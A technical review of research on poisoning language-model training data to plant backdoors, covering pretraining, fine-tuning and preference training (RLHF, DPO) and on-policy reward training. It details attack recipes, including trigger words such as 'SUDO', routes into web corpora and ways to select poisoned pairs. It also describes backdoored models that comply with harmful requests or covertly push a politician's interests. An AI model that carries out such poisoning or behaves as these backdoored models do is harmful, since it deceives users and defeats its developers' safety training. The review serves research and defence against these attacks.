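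Souly and colleagues measured success by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 200 means the text is as unpredictable as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. They judged that an increase of 50 after the trigger already made the text noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, and the text stayed coherent without the trigger.

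The poisoned share is calculated from the average length of a poisoned document, which is 1,680 tokens. At that length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, whatever the size of the model. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need if success depended on poisoning the same share of the training data as in the smallest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share with 250 documents | Documents for a constant share |
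|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

From the first row to the last, the training data grows by a factor of about 22 (260/12) and the poisoned share shrinks by the same factor, yet the attack works equally well in both cases. Poisoning the largest model at the 0.1 per cent assumed earlier would have taken about 155,000 documents.

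The logistic model predicts this, because clean examples leave the trigger's weight unchanged. A real network could have behaved differently, since clean training changes the features the trigger relies on.

In a second set of experiments, which used the switch to German, Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and continued training it on data that was 0.1 to 5 per cent poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data, but they have not tested this further.

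### The same pattern in fine-tuning

In the fine-tuning experiments, the trigger was meant to make an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it normally refused. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those without it. When a request contained a phrase similar to the trigger, the model behaved normally 93 per cent of the time.

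Souly and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results in which the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that formula, a hundred times as much data raises the number needed for 80 per cent success by only about a sixth, though they caution that many other formulas would fit.

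The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only when the rest of the training stays the same. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 were enough at the highest step size tried, but 90 were needed at a sixteenth of that step size. The order of the data matters too. Poison at the start of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

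### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors, do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a small model write gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

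The researchers chose simple payloads like gibberish and German because these are out of place at any stage of training, so they could be measured as training went on. A model fresh from pretraining has not yet been trained to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text whether or not a trigger is present. Testing for harmful compliance would have meant putting every model through safety training first.

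Applying the result to larger datasets is also an extrapolation. Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the Olmo 3 models described earlier used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At that size, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 0.000007 per cent of the data, a share 23 times smaller than in the largest test. The trend shows no sign of a limit up to 260 billion tokens, but none of these experiments used more.

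### Getting text into a web-scale corpus

Poisoning becomes more practical as models grow, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant. The attacker still has to get only a few hundred documents into the training data, while developers collect text from more sources and have less chance of checking each one.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways of doing this. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the pictures separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures in a collection of 400 million. They bought some of these domains and recorded who was still downloading the datasets, but did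 not serve any poisoned pictures. If they had, over 800 downloads would have been exposed to them.

The other route is Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can change an article just before it is copied, and the change stays in the snapshot even if editors undo it on the site within minutes, as they do with most vandalism. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text this way, which is about 0.27 per cent of one well-known training corpus.

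Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used either method. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six added checks that detect changed images. They also suggested that Wikipedia randomise the order of its snapshots or hold back recent edits.

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comments on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data as a product of three steps:

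- 3.4 per cent of the pages in a large public web crawl have a comment section.
- 71.9 per cent of comments survive when software extracts the text from the page.
- 5.5 per cent of those pages pass the filters for language and quality.

The product is 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, so the estimate doesn't include the effect of moderation or protection against bots. It is also based on only one developer's filters.

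This result and that of Souly and colleagues do not together show that a comment campaign could backdoor a large model. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and contained long stretches of payload. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack, the one for which 250 documents were enough, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose.

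They tested whether such prose could make a model prefer one brand over another, which needs no trigger. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.001 per cent of the training data, about 520,000 tokens, raised the model's preference for the attacker's brand from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent. After instruction tuning, its preference was only 2.3 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned model's. Souly and colleagues had used a similar amount of text to make a model's output break down almost completely after the trigger.

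Other evidence suggests that filters may not be enough. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appears in the training data, according to Souly and colleagues. The attacker optimises other text so that training on it has the same effect as training on the secret pair. In a 360-million-parameter model, poison making up 0.003 per cent of the data had an effect far too strong to be chance. However, the secret response was only one token long, and the prompt was 256 tokens long.

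There is also one reported case outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that the model DeepSeek R1 learned from it how to bypass its safety training. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

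### Broad payloads: secret loyalties

The main reply to this is that most attackers have little use for gibberish. Banerjee and Aarne rank possible payloads by sophistication. They think simple backdoors, such as a phrase that makes a model write insecure code, are already feasible. The most sophisticated payloads in their ranking are *secret loyalties*, where a model works covertly for a person or organisation and chooses suitable actions itself. They think current models can't scheme in this way without a trigger, but may soon be able to.

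Lamerton and Roger built a limited version. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme and harmful acts, but only when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. No fixed phrase marks such a conversation, so the model has to detect the situation and then write encouragement that fits it.

After training on about 60,000 conversations, the three models produced the payload in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of suitable test conversations. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer one fixed sentence with another, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples.

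They attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload, but the trigger also changed, from an exact sentence to a judgement about the user. Other results suggest that an open-ended payload is not in itself hard to plant. Answering in German and complying with harmful requests are both open-ended, and Souly and colleagues planted each in at least one model with around 100 examples or fewer. Those models could already write German and answer questions, so the poison only had to connect an existing ability to a phrase. Likewise, a large model can already identify a famous politician and describe what would help them. It is therefore unclear how much of the 60,000 is needed for recognising the situation and how much for the behaviour.

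To keep the loyalty narrow, the training data also included conversations in which the model refused users whose views were not extreme or who favoured a different politician. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without these conversations.

| Share of conversations with the payload | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme views that favour the chosen politician | 69.5% | 77.0% |
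| Views that are not extreme | 1.5% | 22.0% |
| Extreme views that favour another politician | 0% | 19.0% |

The misfires in the last row clustered on politicians from the same camp, which suggests that this model had learned to favour a group. Even when the planted answer was a fixed sentence, the model still gave it to 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger after about 1,000 examples, and it took 16,000 examples to bring this down to 1 per cent. Counting only the examples needed for the payload to appear greatly underestimates how many a usable backdoor needs.

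The loyalty was also fragile. It appeared in only 40 to 50 per cent of conversations when an automated tester conversed with the three models, even though the tester knew both the politician and the situation that should set off the payload. Some of those responses may not reflect loyalty, because the unpoisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations. Lamerton and Roger also had help from an extra loss term that preserves normal behaviour.

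Their results agree with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They held the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000 and diluted the poison from 12.5 to 3.125 per cent of the data. The success rate varied between 55.5 and 64.5 per cent without a clear trend. The number required for a broad payload may therefore also be roughly constant, but it could be much larger. Tens of thousands of conversations that urge people to extreme acts are harder to hide than 250 documents. When a language model rated 100 random examples from the most diluted set, it gave the highest level of concern to three, one of which was poison.

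### Inductive backdoors

An attacker may not have to write out the broad payload. Lamerton and Roger mention *inductive backdoors*, which arise when a model generalises from examples that are each harmless. The model can infer a trigger or a behaviour that the data never contained.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes one such experiment. The training data pairs prompts that mention the year 2027 with Israeli dishes, and prompts that mention 2024, 2025 or 2026 with dishes from other countries chosen at random. No single example looks suspicious, since all are about food. After training, the model extended the association between 2027 and Israel to unrelated questions. One repair method worked on several ordinary backdoors by acting on internal features they share, but it did not reliably remove this one.

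Triggers can spread in the same way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) calls trained behaviour a "surprising backdoor" when it also appears under system prompts that were not in the training data. For a model trained with an instruction to write in capital letters, the paper's tests include paraphrases of that instruction and instructions with the same structure that ask for bold or italics.

Such generalisation weakens the argument that broad payloads need large amounts of conspicuous data, but it does not make these payloads easy to control. Many rules fit the attacker's examples, and the model's earlier training determines which one it learns. Near-misses can rule out only the unwanted rules that the attacker foresees. Testing the attack on the attacker's own model may give misleading results, because the victim's model may generalise differently from the same data.

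## From 2023: poisoning judgements of which completion is better

In preference training, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, an attacker may control only the label marking which of two completions is better. This attacker can't add new text, but can make training favour the worse completion whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Whether that changes the finished model's output depends partly on how the developer uses the labelled pairs.

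### Two ways to train on preference pairs

Both methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each completion y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers one completion to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In the first method, the developer trains a reward model to produce the scores. For a pair with chosen completion y⁺ and rejected completion y⁻, the loss is

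L_reward = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model π to write completions that score highly, commonly with the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far π has moved from its starting version, π_ref.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the reward model. Given that penalty, the ideal language model would assign each completion a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for r and inserting the result into the loss above gives a loss that depends only on the language model:

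L_DPO = −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

In theory, then, both methods train towards the same model, so if one is easier to poison, the reason must be a difference in how they train.

### What reversing a label does

Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the two completions are a refusal and a harmful answer. A reward model scores them 1 and −1, a difference of 2. In a DPO run with β = 0.1, the refusal's log-probability has risen by 10 since the start and the harmful answer's has fallen by 10, which also makes a difference of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The two losses are therefore equal:

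| | Correct label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen minus rejected | 2 | −2 |
| Probability given to the label | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Push, 1 − probability | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The reversed label produces a gradient about seven times as large as the correct label would, as also happens with a wrong label in a classifier. For simplicity, suppose one step of size 1 could adjust the scores or log-probabilities directly. The reward model's scores would move from 1 and −1 to 0.12 and −0.12, but the language model would not change. In DPO, the same step would make the harmful answer 9 per cent more probable and the refusal 8 per cent less probable.

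The trigger is part of the prompt that both completions share, so any fixed bonus for it cancels out when their scores are compared. The reward model has to learn that the trigger changes how harm is scored. If harm normally lowers a completion's score by two points and the trigger raises the harmful completion's score by w·s, the log-odds of preferring the harmful completion are −2 + w·s. This is the same logistic model as before, which suggests that a reward model should be about as easy to poison as a classifier.

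### 2023: an annotator with a secret word

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an attacker who is one of the people a developer pays to compare completions. The attacker writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word, and marks the more harmful of the two completions as the better one. The goal is a *universal* backdoor, where adding the word to any harmful request makes the model comply.

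They simulated this on about 42,500 pairs that Anthropic had published for training models to be harmless. In a random share of the pairs, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often the safer completion in a triggered test pair got the higher score.

| Poisoning rate | 0 | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
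|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 73.3% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| 13 billion parameters | 76.3% | 45.1% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 pairs, cut accuracy with the trigger from 75 to 44 per cent, averaged over the two model sizes. Accuracy without the trigger stayed normal even when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned. Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token, worked about as well.

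The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the language model. Rando and Tramèr trained language models of both sizes with PPO against the poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward models and compared the language models' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The universal backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned about 5 per cent of the pairs, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model.

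The accuracy figures suggest part of the reason. An unpoisoned reward model agrees with the annotators only about 75 per cent of the time, so a complete reversal would lower its accuracy to about 25 per cent, not zero. At 44 per cent accuracy, the model favours harmful answers only slightly more often than safe ones. At 5 per cent poisoning, the reversal is nearly complete. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model favoured harmful answers more confidently as the poisoning rate rose.

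### Testing why the second step is hard

During PPO, the attacker neither writes nor labels the completions, so the language model itself has to produce the harmful answers to triggered prompts. More poisoned data helps the attack by strengthening the reward model's preference for these answers and putting more triggered prompts into the PPO stage.

Rando and Tramèr found that neither the size of the language model nor training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made a clear difference to the attack. Running PPO for two passes through the data instead of one made the attack succeed at 3 per cent poisoning, though less strongly than one pass at 5 per cent.

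They take this to mean that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Two passes at 3 per cent present more triggered prompts than one at 5 per cent, about 2,550 against 2,130. But the reward model's backdoor was also weaker at 3 per cent, where its accuracy on triggered pairs was 38 per cent, compared with 28 per cent at the higher rate. The test therefore doesn't show whether the lower rate itself or the weaker backdoor in the reward model explains the result. It also doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding about the number of poisoned examples, because the size of the dataset never changed.

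Rando and Tramèr needed less poison for a narrower goal. When they poisoned only conversations about murder, 3 per cent was enough, but the backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful topics.

They also trained models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, this did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts, and they conclude that a universal backdoor depends on reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues later planted such a backdoor using only supervised examples, which is evidence against this as a general rule. The two experiments used different models and data, and the harmful completions in the older dataset may have been poor examples of compliance.

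Rando and Tramèr reused the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage, as Anthropic had done, so the trigger appeared there too. They assumed that a developer would do the same, but did not test this assumption. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during PPO, and the language model could not earn a reward for responding to it. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checks the labels. The 5 per cent threshold therefore applies to conditions that favour the attacker.

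### Best-of-Venom: two conditions for reaching the language model

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more control by allowing new pairs to be added to a public dataset, including completions written for the attack. The payload is a favourable or unfavourable mention of one of six targets, such as Coca Cola or refugees. The attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but it shows what the second step requires.

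In most of the added pairs, the preferred reply contains the wanted mention and the other is an ordinary rejected reply. The rest teach the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with the opposite sentiment, much as near-misses do for a trigger. The poison made up 1 per cent of 349,000 pairs from Reddit and 4.6 per cent of 44,000 pairs from Anthropic. The replies with the wanted mention also went into the supervised data.

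The poisoned reward models scored replies containing the mention the attacker wanted higher than the original preferred replies in 88 per cent of the Anthropic pairs and 90 per cent of the Reddit pairs. Unpoisoned reward models did so in 22 per cent of the Anthropic pairs and 65 per cent of the Reddit pairs, so on the Reddit data much of the preference existed without poisoning.

For the second step, Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training, which is simpler than PPO. An 11-billion-parameter language model writes 32 completions to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on those picks. They repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10 per cent of answers. Of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable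 cases, at least 95 per cent of answers contained the mention. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases stayed at 3 per cent or below.

With one exception, the attack failed unless the reward model rated the poisoned reply higher at least 82.8 per cent of the time. It always succeeded if the language model already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3 per cent of its completions before best-of-N training. A corrupted reward model is therefore of little use if the language model produces that mention too rarely.

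Conversely, when an unpoisoned reward model ranked the poisoned language model's completions, it rarely picked those with the mentions the attacker wanted until most completions contained one. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking the data for the two stages from different sources. They also acknowledge that their attack can be too strong, since a model that mentions Coca Cola in almost every answer would be easy to notice.

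### Is direct preference optimisation easier to poison?

DPO trains directly on the attacker's pairs, so the language model never has to produce the payload by chance. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack on the same data with three models of about 7 billion parameters. They report that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4 per cent for PPO.

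That figure depends on which pairs the attacker poisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a copy of the model on clean data, then reversed the pairs where that copy scored the chosen completion furthest above the rejected one. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers were when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
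|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, 2 passes | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 2.45 | 2.93 |
| Random pairs, 5 passes | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| Selected pairs, 2 passes | 1.79 | 2.09 | 2.50 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Selected pairs, 5 passes | 2.28 | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, as in Rando and Tramèr's main experiment, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data had almost no effect. The attack needed about 4 per cent, which is close to the PPO threshold of 5 per cent. However, the PPO threshold was for a single pass over the data, whereas the selected pairs worked at 0.5 per cent only after several passes.

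Selecting which pairs to poison seems to help more with DPO than with PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that choosing pairs by their difference in reward did not make the PPO attack more efficient, and suspect that PPO's two stages offer some protection. But an ordinary annotator would struggle to make this selection, because it requires the whole dataset and a copy of the victim's model. The best pairs also differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 per cent of their top 0.5 per cent of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

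A smaller β made the attack more effective, because it lets the model move further from its starting version. The trigger mattered too. To make the model harmful in general by reversing labels without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25 per cent of the data, even with selected pairs. Filters designed for images did not help much. Removing the examples with the highest loss works well against mislabelled pictures but missed most of the poison.

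Even with DPO, a model can learn the attacker's preference without writing the payload. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs with 10 per cent poisoned pairs, intended to make models express negative views of AI. The learned preference carried over only partly to the models' answers to new prompts. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the chosen completion's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so training can reduce the loss by making the rejected completion less probable, even if the chosen one stays rare.

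### Anger as a trigger

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, used a trigger that ordinary users might supply themselves. The attack aims to make the model give harmful answers when a request is violent and the user sounds angry, whatever words they use. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,700 angry sentences for training and 560 for testing. They grouped the training sentences by a language model's internal features and took the most typical sentence from each group as a trigger. They then added these triggers to violent requests and reversed the labels, as Rando and Tramèr had done.

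The figures below give the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B after DPO. The last two rows use 100 different sentences at 1 per cent poisoning and 2,000 at 10 per cent.

| Trigger in the poisoned pairs | 1%: training trigger | 1%: new angry sentence | 10%: training trigger | 10%: new angry sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 71.0% | 47.8% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| One random angry sentence | 67.3% | 49.1% | 79.8% | 53.3% |
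| Many random angry sentences | 66.6% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Many typical angry sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

Typical sentences clearly generalise best. The first row gives a rough baseline, because those models never saw anger used as a trigger. They still gave harmful answers to about half of the angry violent requests, so only the 24 points above that baseline at 1 per cent poisoning, and the 34 points at 10 per cent, are evidence of a backdoor tied to anger.

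It is also doubtful that the backdoor fires only on its trigger. Across models and settings, 12 to 28 per cent of answers to inputs that should not fire it were harmful. Only a quarter of these inputs were violent requests without anger, which most resemble the trigger, and the rest were requests for ordinary help. The rate on the calm violent requests could therefore be much higher than the average.

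Dutta and colleagues also compare the two training methods more directly, using the same poison in both. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful when violent requests came with new angry sentences.

| | DPO, 1% poison | PPO, 1% poison | DPO, 10% poison | PPO, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7% | 57.3% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 65.5% | 81.2% | 75.4% |

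DPO was easier to poison, but only by 3 to 7 points. PPO training also implanted part of the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, well below Rando and Tramèr's threshold. This may be because Dutta and colleagues confined both the poison and the triggered tests to violent requests, making their attack more like the narrow one on murder. They also tuned the training settings in trials with the "SUDO" attack, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do.

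### PoisonBench: results across 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models, poisoning the preference data used for DPO but not the data for the supervised stage. In one attack, they poisoned 3 per cent of the preference pairs so that the model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured success as the increase in mentions over an unpoisoned model.

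Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. It also varied by target within the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 47 points for Trump and less than 1 for immigration. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Without the trigger, behaviour usually changed by less than 2 points.

The second attack poisoned 5 per cent of another dataset to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the trigger was present. Fu and colleagues found that helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale, but honesty fell by at most 12. Changing the training loss made only a modest difference. In a related test on Llama 2 7B, the average damage was 30 points with DPO and 23 with the most resistant of five methods, and a method designed for noisy labels hardly helped.

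The choice of trigger mattered far more. These are the increases in mentions of Tesla, in percentage points:

| Trigger | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |

Trigger phrases that look out of place work best. Common words such as "please" probably work badly because they also appear in clean prompts with normal answers, which weakens their link to the payload. An annotator who wants an inconspicuous trigger may therefore need to poison more comparisons.

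Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, ρ, and found that the logarithm of the mention frequency f rises in a straight line. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B, they fitted

ln f = 143.37ρ − 7.41

By this formula, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data would therefore raise mentions only from 0.06 to 0.12 per cent of answers, which seems at odds with the paper's conclusion that even a little poison can change a model greatly. The formula also cannot hold at every poisoning rate, since the fit for Trump on the same model gives a frequency above 100 per cent at 3 per cent poisoning.

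The backdoors also spread to inputs that Fu and colleagues had not trained on. Paraphrases of "What do you think?" lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the exact phrase. In another test, each prompt stated the current year, and they poisoned the labels for 2024 and 2025 but kept normal labels for 2022 and 2023. Helpfulness was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), though neither year appeared in training.

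### Users who can only vote

Some developers also train on the votes of ordinary users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot edit the model's text or the training data. The attack uses no trigger at test time and is meant to change the model's answers for every user, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense.

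The attacker has to make the model produce the payload before voting for it. Hillel and colleagues prompt the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and then they vote for the false one. The random choice makes the false statement appear often enough for them to reward it, but not so often that training has little left to change.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned, using a method that learns from single positive or negative votes. The false statements described an invented animal. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false description 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent after it. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the attacker's prompts also contained the question of interest.

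When the model had to answer in its own words, it repeated the claim in only 16 per cent of answers, even with 5,000 of the 10,000 examples poisoned. An attacker with direct access to the training data could make the claim appear in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. One possible reason for the lower rate is that the model linked the false claim partly to the instruction to choose at random, which was missing from the test questions. The instruction would then have acted as an unintended trigger.

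Insecure code was easier to plant. After the attack, 60 per cent of the programs the model wrote for the test tasks skipped a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model can already do is easier than replacing what it knows with a new claim. The invented-animal attack was much weaker with DPO than with single votes, at 11 per cent in multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in open-ended answers.

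## From 2025: when the model is rewarded for completions it generates itself

In *on-policy training*, the model learns from completions it writes itself, so an attacker who controls only the data cannot write the payload into those completions. PPO is one such method, but an attacker can corrupt its reward model with mislabelled preference pairs. Developers who train on mathematics, science or code often replace the reward model with an automatic check, called a *verifiable reward*. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls such training "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because it uses no preference labels. An attacker can still tamper with the prompts, the answer keys or the scores.

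### How a model learns from its own completions

A common method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). One training step has four parts:

1. The developer takes a prompt x from the dataset.
2. The model writes a group of G completions, y₁ to y_G. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
3. A checker gives each completion a score r, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
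4. Training makes completions that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

The *advantage* sets the direction and strength of the change for completion i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Training then adjusts the model π to increase (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ln π(yᵢ | x), usually with extra terms that limit how much the model changes in one step.

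If two of eight completions are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct completion has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) point out in *Hail to the Thief* that the same advantage applies to every token of a completion. Whatever the model wrote alongside a correct answer therefore also becomes more probable, whether or not it helped produce the answer.

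### Why a rare payload is hard to reinforce

Suppose an attacker adds prompts with a trigger and somehow arranges for the payload to score 1 and everything else 0. If the model writes the payload with probability p, a group of eight completions contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.001, this is 0.8 per cent. In the other 99.2 per cent of groups, all the scores are 0, so the update is zero.

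The logistic model from earlier sections also gives the size of the push on the payload's log-odds. The push is √(k(8 − k))/8 if k of the eight completions show the payload, and 1 − p for a supervised example that contains it. The table assumes a model that doesn't change during training and five passes through 200 poisoned prompts, which makes 1,000 groups and 8,000 completions.

| Probability of the payload, p | Groups that contain it | Payloads in 8,000 completions | Average push per group | Push from a supervised example |
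|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 8 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 80 | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 800 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

An unlikely payload gets the strongest push in supervised training but almost none in on-policy training. At p = 0.001, the supervised push is nearly 400 times as strong. In a real model, each rewarded payload makes the next one more likely, so on-policy learning can speed up after a slow start, but only if the model writes the payload at least once.

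This also rules out the simplest triggers. A meaningless word such as "SUDO" doesn't make an unpoisoned model any more likely to write the payload, so adding it to a prompt doesn't change p. The attacker needs either a payload that the model already produces fairly often or a trigger that makes the payload more likely even before training.

Changing the answer key works only for payloads that the model already generates some of the time. If the attacker marks C as correct on every multiple-choice question that contains the trigger, a model that guesses at random among four options will pick C at least once in about 90 per cent of groups of eight completions, and training can then reinforce that choice. If the key contains an arbitrary six-digit number, the model will almost never write it.

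Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. If the model starts with probability α of giving the rewarded completion, the number of scored attempts it needs grows in proportion to 1/α. When the model does no better than chance, α is about k⁻ᴺ for a completion of N tokens and a vocabulary of k, so the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length. Scoring the text after every token removes the exponential growth, but checking only the final answer does not. They assume that each prompt has exactly one right completion. An open-ended payload is easier to learn, because α is then the combined probability of the completions that would serve the attacker.

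Studies of ordinary training also suggest that rewards mostly strengthen what a model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained on verifiable rewards solves almost no problems that it couldn't solve before, given enough attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5 per cent held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. In a smaller training run, rewards raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. The question isn't settled, since Yang also cites work reporting that prolonged training widens the range of solvable problems.

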